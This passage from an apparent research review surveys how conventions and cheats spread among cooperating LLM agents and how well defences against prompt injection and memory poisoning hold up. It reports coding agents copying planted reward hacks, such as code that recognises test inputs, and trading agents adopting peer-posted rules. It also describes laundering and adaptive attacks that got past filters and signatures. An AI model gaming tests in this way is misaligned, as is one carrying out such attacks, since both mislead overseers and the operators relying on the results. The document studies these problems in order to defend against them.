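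If both terms are 0.14, which adds up to the average for typographic habits, an agent that sees only form A writes it 86 per cent of the time. If both are 0.045, matching the average for coined terms, the figure rises to 95.5 per cent. Coined terms are therefore the best evidence of copying, since an agent is unlikely to invent the same one by itself.

The evidence is weaker for some other choices. Agents often put words such as "OECD" in their usernames, but those working on the same page usually had the same kind of task, so two agents could both have taken the word from their task. The logs also don't show which visible text an agent read.

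De Marzo and colleagues argue that whoever writes first on such a site could steer everyone who comes later. This is plausible for a notice board too, especially when a post introduces a scoring convention and the agents don't already have one. But the researchers analysed ordinary edits and did not test whether a planted rule would spread or change any agent's answers.

Frequent copying is especially dangerous if agents don't check whether it helps. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), language-model agents copied more often than any other group tested, including people. Their copying correlated only weakly with their scores (0.25, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for two conventional statistical strategies).

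### Cheating in research and coding swarms

An experimenter can distinguish copying from independent discovery by controlling what each agent sees. Vaid (2026) did this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using coding tasks from ImpossibleBench, the benchmark that Zhang used. The tasks include faulty tests that agents can pass only by cheating. Agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

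The table shows how often agents cheated, depending on how many teammates' cheats the record listed as accepted.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. In all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead.

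Luna's high starting rate probably comes from one sentence telling agents that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 Luna agents cheated when working alone with this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence. Agents can therefore start cheating without an example to copy if a line about how the system works seems to permit it. A hostile post on a notice board could contain such a line.

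Zhang found no violations after agents learned that a peer had edited a test. Vaid's agents could cheat more easily, because their record usually showed working code and an official label, and they could write code that recognised the test's input without editing the test file. The label clearly mattered, since adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating by Luna from 96 to 68 per cent. But most still copied, which suggests that the example also taught them a method.

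Vaid then placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled work. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent. On another, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Agents sometimes cheated before any neighbour had done so, which means they discovered some of the cheating independently. In a follow-up experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail was enough to raise cheating from zero to 14 per cent.

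Honest agents could discourage cheating by posting warnings. In the large networks, warnings kept the cheating rate at 12 per cent after three rounds. In smaller teams, 20 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning in the chat if the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did if it was already marked as accepted in the record.

Paglieri and colleagues had seen a similar problem in a 2026 case study of autonomous research swarms. According to Vaid, some agents in the swarms reported a cheat to the group but had no tools to stop it from spreading. Enforcing a rule, unlike reporting a violation, requires the power to remove the offending work, reverse its approval or exclude the agent responsible.

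Operators can also write rules for a swarm in advance. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) describes 18 physics-research agents with a shared board. The agents were told to criticise another agent's claim in about one post in five. If most agents were converging on one approach, each had to consider whether an unexplored one would be a better use of its budget. For comparison, isolated agents received the same instructions without the passages about working with others.

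### Trading rules that spread in days

In a trading experiment with no attacker and no planted posts, posted rules resembling scoring conventions spread. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which ran 200 agents, called managers, for seven trading days from 1 to 9 October 2026. Each traded its own account of $100,000 in simulated money at live market prices.

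The managers ran on Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, with five groups of ten managers for each model. In one group the managers had no contact with peers, in three they used different kinds of message board, and in one they could read each other's published notes. All the groups had the same basic instructions, tools and schedule, and the software recorded what each manager received from its peers before it acted.

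Three decision thresholds reached nine or ten of a group's ten managers within one to four trading days:

- An Opus manager posted a rule on 2 October to halve its holding in a semiconductor fund if the fund fell more than 2 per cent behind the wider market while certain other funds rose. Five members restated the rule within 80 minutes, and all ten were using it in their reasoning or notes before the market opened on 5 October.
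- In the same group, all ten managers moved the price at which they would automatically sell shares in the chipmaker TSM to between $438 and $442. Eight chose exactly $440.
- A DeepSeek manager suggested treating an oil price below $90 as a signal to reduce energy holdings. The recipient turned this into a two-step rule with thresholds of $90 and $85, which nine managers had adopted by 6 October.

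The rules could change as they spread. One manager restated the semiconductor rule less than half an hour after it appeared, but planned to sell a third to a half of the holding.

Managers can make the same trade without copying each other. Every Opus manager bought TSM, including all ten that worked in isolation, and five of those ten bought it at the same price in the same second. If Fayaz and colleagues had studied only the groups with boards, these purchases could have looked like imitation. The semiconductor and oil rules are better evidence of imitation, because almost no managers running on the same model used them outside the groups where they were posted.

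A fourth threshold was a warning level of 3.5 per cent for a measure of credit risk. All ten managers on one Opus board adopted it, and three said they had taken it from the board. But nine of ten managers in another Opus group wrote the same level without any post on their board having mentioned it, so an agent's use of a number it has seen on a board doesn't prove that the agent copied it.

Fayaz and colleagues also compared pairs of managers by when they started work each morning. Some pairs started less than a minute apart, too close for either to see the other's new post, while others started far enough apart for the later manager to see the earlier one's post. Among managers on boards, seeing the post made the later manager 6.8 percentage points more likely to reuse a phrase of at least eight words. Pairs that started together still shared such a phrase 14 per cent of the time, because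 they had received similar research or used the same templates.

The new posts had no detectable effect on trades that morning. The estimated increase in matching trades was 2.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 4.1 to a rise of 9.3, so a moderate effect is still possible. This comparison covers only one morning, but the three thresholds took days to spread.

Over the whole experiment, members of groups with contact sold the same stock at similar times more often than members of isolated groups. The table shows the share of sales that came within 30 minutes of another member's sale of the same stock.

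| Model | Isolated group | Groups with contact |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14% | 53–91% |
| Grok 4.6 | 31% | 40–75% |
| Opus 5.5 | 53% | 62–71% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 34% | 60–83% |

The pattern is consistent, but each model had only one group of each kind. Members of a group may also have sold together partly because they already held the same stocks.

Every peer post was labelled untrusted, and the agents were instructed never to treat one as authorisation, but the thresholds still spread. Fayaz and colleagues did not run matching groups without the label, so the label may have slowed the spread.

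A false report spread even faster than these rules. A DeepSeek manager read a news item about an attack in March, mistook it for a new attack, and published the claim in its notes. Another manager repeated the claim within two and a half minutes, and a third used it in its reasoning. A fourth checked the claim and published a correction about five minutes later. The software delivered the correction to the first manager the next day, but that manager's notes still described a new attack when the study ended.

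### Attempts and obedience on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for agents, is far larger than any of these boards. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites a study of more than 770,000 registered agents there. Individual users and organisations run such agents on their own systems, with no central coordinator. An attacker could therefore try to reach other people's agents by posting there, without breaking into anyone's pipeline.

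Researchers can count attempted attacks on a public network by searching for posts that contain hostile instructions, but this doesn't show how many agents read those posts or obeyed them. An agent that obeyed might act in its owner's email or files, where the researchers can't see it. A reply that agrees with a post doesn't prove that the agent acted on it, since Fayaz and colleagues found that posts changed what managers wrote without detectably changing that morning's trades.

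*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes discussion boards for agents working on research problems, where an automated moderation step checks posts before they appear. Filtering like this makes prompt injection attempts harder to count, because the visible posts would not include any that moderation had blocked.

To show that an injection worked, researchers would need to confirm that an agent received the hostile post, then compare its actions with those of similar agents that did not receive it. The trading experiment recorded what agents were exposed to and what they did, and it had isolated groups for comparison, but nobody planted a hostile rule. Vaid planted cheats and measured how agents responded, but the cheats helped the agents pass their own tests.

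That difference in motive makes it hard to estimate an attacker's chances from these cases. The OpenAI agents, the wiki editors and Vaid's coding agents all had something to gain from following one another. A reader in the supplier example gains nothing by favouring Bidder B, so a hostile rule might spread less. But an attacker can choose when to post and keep rewriting the rule until it looks useful, which could help it spread.

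## Defences and how far they have been tested

A company can try to stop a hostile scoring rule from biasing its choice of supplier when an agent writes the rule, when other agents read it, when they report their scores or when the decider combines the scores. Most tests of these defences used stored memories or direct messages rather than a notice board, and most counted forbidden actions rather than biased scores.

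### Writing: a separate channel for rules

The company can keep its scoring criteria in a store that only the purchasing manager can change, and leave the notice board for facts and questions. An agent can propose a new rule on the board, but the software treats it as a note until the manager approves it. The software has to enforce this, because a compromised agent may ignore an instruction not to post rules.

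*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a similar split between untrusted candidate memory and trusted memory. The software that runs the agent controls what moves from one to the other. Trusted entries must follow a fixed structure, so they can express less than free prose. An agent with direct file access could also bypass the split unless the operating system blocks it.

A policy store needs a reliable way to withdraw rules as well as add them. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) studies memories that record false permissions even when there is no attacker. If an update meant to remove a permission is faulty and the software rejects it, the permission can stay in force. No method tested on *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for shared memory, consistently combined useful answers with access control and reliable deletion.

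*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tested MemClaw, a live service that controls who can read and write shared entries. Each entry carries its writer's identity, its history and a scope that limits who can read it. Agents have trust levels from 0 (read only) to 3 (can write to other groups' memory).

In 50 chains of four entries, each derived from the one before, MemClaw returned the right writer every time. Its access control was weaker. An agent at trust level 1 could fetch another group's entry by its identifier, because that route checked only which customer the agent belonged to. After the operator fixed this, all 36 attempts by level-1 agents failed. Searches that should have left out a restricted entry still returned it 44 per cent of the time.

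When MemClaw accepted two contradictory entries, the newer one replaced the older in all 90 cases. This works for updates such as a changed address, but it could let a compromised agent replace a legitimate rule by posting a contradictory one later, unless the service also compares the writers' authority. In the same test, a duplicate filter rejected 206 of 400 entries before they reached the contradiction check, partly because the test entries were so similar. The filter could likewise reject an objection that repeats most of a hostile rule's wording.

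Nobody attacked MemClaw in these experiments, and three of the five authors work at Caura.ai, which publishes the test software. The results support only the guarantee that the service can identify who wrote an entry.

### Authority that follows the source

Labelling each note with its writer's name isn't enough in the supplier example, because an honest agent restated a hostile rule from a brochure. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes TMA-NM, a system that keeps the original source attached to each memory. It labels memories by the channel they arrived through, never by their content. A user or trusted tool can authorise an action, but outside text can't, and neither can an agent's own note, though the note can inform the decision.

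Anything an agent or tool derives from outside text inherits its low-authority label, so paraphrasing the text doesn't raise its authority. An agent can act on a value from an outside source only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action.

Louck tested this on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Some attacks made the hostile text look trustworthy by having the agent summarise it, having a trusted tool repeat it, or planting several sources that agreed.

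| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging each memory by its content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing links from each memory to its sources | 0% | 47% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

TMA-NM still allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. Louck also used a program to check all 3,270 reachable states of a small formal model, with three memory slots and up to two sessions, and found no violation. Extending this result to larger systems depends partly on an argument made by hand. The guarantee also depends on correct labels and independent sources. In a separate test, attackers who controlled two independent trusted sources succeeded 67 per cent of the time.

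This guarantee doesn't cover the supplier example. It applies to actions such as payments and changed settings, and Louck puts memory shared between agents out of scope. Biased answers remained common under every defence, including TMA-NM, and a bid score counts as an answer. The company could still apply the principle by treating adding a scoring rule as an action that needs approval.

### Reading: labelling or withholding a post

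In 2024, Lee and Tiwari tried to stop Prompt Infection by putting the sending agent's name in front of each message. This tagging reduced the attack's success by only 5 per cent. It worked much better in combination with other defences:

- With an instruction never to alter the user's instructions, 3 per cent of attacks succeeded.
- With the user's instructions repeated around each agent's message, 16 per cent succeeded.
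- With marking, which inserts a special symbol to set agents' text apart, none succeeded.

Marking alone also stopped every attack at first, but 76 per cent succeeded once Lee and Tiwari adapted the injection to it. They wrote all the attacks by hand, so a success rate of zero is weak evidence about current attackers. Tags are also less informative on a notice board, where every post comes from an agent. In the trading experiment, rules spread even though the software labelled every peer post as untrusted.

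Instead of labelling doubtful text, a system can keep it out of the reader's context window. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, give each stored claim a kind, which can be a description, attribute, preference, rule or permission, in rising order of force. The claim also has an authority, the strongest kind its source may establish. The system treats the claim *c* as the weaker of the two:

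λ(*c*) = min(κ(*c*), α(*c*))

κ is the claim's kind and α is its authority. A brochure can establish only descriptions, so its scoring rule counts as a description. The system supplies the text when a reader asks what the brochure claims, but withholds it when the reader asks how to award points for support, because that request calls for a rule. An agent's own claims inherit the lowest authority of anything it had in view when it wrote them, which would cover a rule restated on a board.

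Li and colleagues tested several defences on four models, using one user's memory and hostile text from outside documents. The table gives the range across the models.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Requests to remember something that worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9–49.8% | 71.5–79.5% |
| Language model that removes hostile text | 10.5–48.2% | 71.5–79.5% |
| TMA-NM | 0.5–2.7% | 2.0–9.6% |
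| SAFE-Mem | 1.5–6.2% | 83.1–86.3% |

Louck tested whether legitimate actions went through, while Li and colleagues tested whether the agent could still tell users what they had asked it to remember, so the poor recall for TMA-NM does not necessarily contradict Louck's results. Li and colleagues' main version of TMA-NM also withheld all memories derived from outside text, although Louck's design allows them in ordinary answers. A looser version that checked only security-relevant values let 39.4 per cent of attacks through. Li and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system, so an independent comparison would be useful.

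When SAFE-Mem showed untrusted claims with a label instead of withholding them, the attack success rate rose from 2.6 to 6.2 per cent with GPT-5.6 Terra and from 6.2 to 19.6 per cent with GPT-4o-mini. Li and colleagues also rewrote every attack to target individual parts of the system, for example by forging an author's name, which raised the success rate by at most 1.4 percentage points. However, SAFE-Mem doesn't assess whether a claim is true, and a user who approves a hostile claim gives it the user's own authority. A purchasing manager could do this by approving a hostile rule that looks neutral.

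One test of SAFE-Mem resembles the case of a compromised agent. Several users shared an agent's memory of work on patient records, and a hostile user planted reasoning that led the agent to the wrong patient. With SAFE-Mem, the agent still drafted code for the wrong patient on 72.4 per cent of the victim's questions, compared with 66.7 per cent without a defence. None of that code ran, because the software detected that the patient's identifier came only from another user's entries. A biased score contains no such identifier, so this check would not catch it.

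Filters that examine an entry's content are less effective. In *MemPoison* (2026), a filter for unusual entries left 43 per cent of responses corrupted and a sanitiser left 27 per cent, compared with 55 to 67 per cent across undefended models. Entries from other agents or tools corrupted more responses than entries from users.

*MAPLE-Guard* (2026) adds checks when agents write, retrieve, promote or reuse one another's memories. It improved results under attack in several multi-agent layouts. However, it needs reliable records of each entry's source, and it may miss hostile entries that stay below its alarm thresholds. In one test, the researchers set some of those source records using their knowledge of which agents were attackers, and a real defender would not have that knowledge.

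### Fourteen routes into a six-agent system

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* tests defences across a whole pipeline of six agents that analyse company filings. The agents are a coordinator and five specialists, which handle retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The attacker controls content that the agents read but not the agents themselves. Each of the 14 attack routes goes through the user's input, tool results, messages between agents or the coordinator's decisions.

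The researchers wrote 50 hostile texts for each route, tried them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest success rate among the three models. They counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role. All the systems, including the baseline, had prompts that instructed agents to reject unauthorised requests.

The defences were:

- **Signing:** each message carries a digital signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it.
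- **Sanitising:** a program checks the format and length of text entering or leaving an agent and looks for instructions.
- **Limited tools:** each agent can use only the tools its role requires.
- **Anomaly detection:** a separate monitor looks for unusual patterns of messages.

| Route | Prompts only | Signing | Sanitising | Limited tools | Anomaly detection | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
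| User input (3 routes) | 19% | 19% | 8.4% | 19% | 14% | 3.8% |
| Tool results (4) | 43% | 43% | 9.5% | 34% | 38% | 4.6% |
| Agent messages (4) | 31% | 2.8% | 31% | 31% | 24% | 1.2% |
| Coordinator (3) | 28% | 18% | 22% | 16% | 4.5% | 3.4% |

The paper reports an overall fall from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent. Weighting each row by its number of routes reproduces the first figure but gives 3.2 per cent for the second, a difference the paper doesn't explain. The fall is large either way, but the precision of the small numbers is doubtful. Four routes with 50 attempts each make 200 attempts, and 1.2 per cent of that is 2.4, so the researchers must have combined the results in some other way.

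Fifty attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate for a single route. Attacks in which a compromised agent put instructions in its output succeeded 36 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 24 to 50 per cent.

When a text failed in early rounds, the researchers revised it to get past the prompts, the weakest defence, but not the remaining four. They acknowledge that an adaptive attacker may do better, and cite a review in which such attackers beat other defences more than 85 per cent of the time. All three models also date from 2024.

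Sanitising made no difference to attacks through agent messages, even though it ran at every agent's boundary. It did reduce attacks through tool results, where an instruction is more out of place. Such a filter would find injected instructions even harder to detect on a notice board full of requests and conventions.

Signing and sanitising added only 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second job with 15 messages between agents, and the sanitiser wrongly flagged just 2.3 per cent of harmless text.

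### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets a reader confirm that a message came from the holder of a certain key and that nobody has altered it since. The paper argues that signing stops hostile messages because injected text can't forge a signature. But in the supplier example, the compromised agent writes the post itself and its own software signs it, so the signature is genuine. The fall from 31 to 2.8 per cent suggests that most of the hostile messages in the test lacked a valid signature. If so, the test provides little evidence about whether signing protects against a compromised agent that signs its own posts.

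A valid signature shows which agent posted the scoring rule, but not whether the rule is right, because the agent may have been misled. Readers also need the company's list of who may set rules, because the signature doesn't show whether the agent is on it.

Signatures still help against someone who edits old posts in the store or posts under another agent's name, which the format of the OpenAI board allowed. Once the company knows which agent is compromised, signatures also help it find and withdraw everything that agent has posted.

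### Reporting: judge first, then read the board

Each reader can score the bids from the documents and the company's criteria before it sees the board, and may revise its scores afterwards. The company keeps both sets, so it can see how far the board changed each reader's scores without relying on the reader's explanation, which often omits what influenced the reader.

Some evidence suggests that earlier text has more influence. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested undefended agents on tasks with four tool calls. Injections succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they arrived with the first result, 15 per cent with the second, 6 per cent with the third and never with the fourth. This may be because early text stays in the context window for every later decision, but the tasks in each group may also have differed. Ahn and Chang's false correction likewise had less effect when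 agents received it after answering once.

An agent that judges before reading the board also judges without the useful notes. It may give Bidder A a low first score because it doesn't yet know how to convert a foreign price. A persuasive post can still change the second score, which the agent gives after reading the board.

The readers can also send the decider fixed fields, such as points for each criterion and page references, instead of free prose. In Hsu and colleagues' chains, leaving out the written reason eliminated most of the drift between agents. Fixed fields don't remove bias that is already in the points.

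Fixed fields can also protect an agent from the documents it reads. Wen and colleagues propose AgentSys, in which the main agent never receives a tool's raw result. Before each call, the main agent declares the fields it needs. A separate worker agent reads the result in its own context window and returns those fields, and the system then discards the worker's context. If a worker requests a tool that changes something, another model checks the request without seeing the untrusted text. If that model rejects the request, the system removes anything that looks like an instruction and tries again.

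On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, AgentSys with GPT-4o-mini cut the attack success rate from 30.7 to 0.8 per cent and completed about as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. Isolation alone cut the rate to 2.2 per cent, but without the checking model and the cleaning step, the agent completed 56 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 64. The full system used about four times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

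Wen and colleagues also tried attacks designed for this system. A handwritten attack on the returned fields succeeded 1.4 per cent of the time, and one repeatedly refined by another model succeeded 2.1 per cent. The main weakness is that a text field can hold any sentence and that the main agent accepts any result in the right file format.

In the supplier example, a worker could return Bidder B's price, certificates and support hours, with no separate field for the brochure's scoring rule. Fields that accept only numbers or fixed options would be safer than text fields. The worker could still return a false value, and a rule that another agent had already posted would still reach agents that read the board. A second worker could read the board for those agents, but Wen and colleagues tested the design only on tool results.

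### Deciding: run the case again without the board

The company can also routinely measure the shift, as described earlier, by repeating a case with the board switched off and comparing the results. This check doesn't depend on recognising a hostile post, so rewording the post won't hide its effect.

MELON, an existing defence, uses a related idea. It repeats a task with the user's request hidden and raises an alarm if the agent still makes similar tool calls, because the untrusted text must then be driving them. In Wen and colleagues' tests, it let 0.9 per cent of attacks through, but under attack the agent completed 17 per cent of users' tasks, compared with 48 per cent without a defence. Because MELON compares tool calls, it would miss a biased score. A board check has to compare scores and hide the board rather than the request.

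If the check were run on the invented contest, the compromised agent would still give Bidder B 100 points without the board, because it has read the brochure. The other four agents would return to 74, so Bidder B's average would fall from 80.8 to 79.2 and Bidder A would win with 80.

A difference in scores between runs with and without the board doesn't prove an attack, since honest notes should affect scores too. Someone still has to find out which posts caused the difference, and deleting them one at a time may not reveal this if several mild posts support the same conclusion. The check also misses bias that reaches the readers directly from the documents, because it is present in both runs. In a system like Han and Zhang's, where the board holds the agents' only memory, switching it off would also remove their own earlier work.

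### The cost for one purchase

Suppose each reader scores both bids in one model call, and a formula averages the scores. An ordinary purchase then takes five calls. Suppose also that the bidders submit ten documents in all.

| Defence | Extra calls | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate channel for rules, with signed posts | 0 | The manager reviews proposed rules |
| One isolated worker for each document | 10 | Readers see only the declared fields |
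| Scoring before reading the board | 5 | Useful notes arrive late |
| Five runs per reader with the board and five without | 45 | Someone investigates any difference |

A single rerun would need only five extra calls, but it would not show whether the 1.6-point change in Bidder B's average was more than random variation. If scores vary from run to run as much as in the earlier example, the change would have a margin of error of about two points either way. Five runs of each kind per reader would reduce that margin to about 0.9 points.

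Scoring first and rerunning can share calls. If every reader scores the bids, reads the board and scores them again, five repetitions take 50 calls and produce both sets of scores. The ten document workers bring the total to 60 calls, twelve times the ordinary number. However, a reader that has just scored the bids may be swayed less by the board than one that starts fresh, so this method could understate the board's effect on ordinary readers.

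Rerunning one purchase in ten at random would reduce the average number of extra calls to 4.5 per purchase, but it would miss nine out of ten attacks aimed at a single contract. The company would do better to rerun large contracts and close contests, where a small shift matters most.

### Who the attacker was in each test

A defence that works against an outside document may fail against a post from another agent in the system, because the post's source doesn't look suspicious and its signature may be valid.

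| Defence | Where the hostile text came from |
|---|---|
| MemClaw | No attacker |
| TMA-NM | Outside content stored in one agent's memory |
| AgentSys | Tool results |
| SAFE-Mem | Outside documents, plus a hostile user of a shared memory in one test |
| The four defences in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* | Users, tool results and messages between agents |
| Tagging | Agents that had already caught Prompt Infection |
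| Content filters in *MemPoison* | Users, tools and other agents |
| MAPLE-Guard | Attacks on the memory of multi-agent systems, with attacker agents in at least one test |

The tests that used messages or memories from other agents come closest to the case of a compromised colleague, but their attackers had different goals from the one in the supplier example. Lee and Tiwari's infected agents passed on scams and stolen data, and the hostile user in the SAFE-Mem test wanted the wrong patient's records. Judging before reading the board and rerunning without it both directly address biased scores, but the evidence for them here is indirect. It comes from experiments on timing and on how far hostile text shifts an agent's answers.
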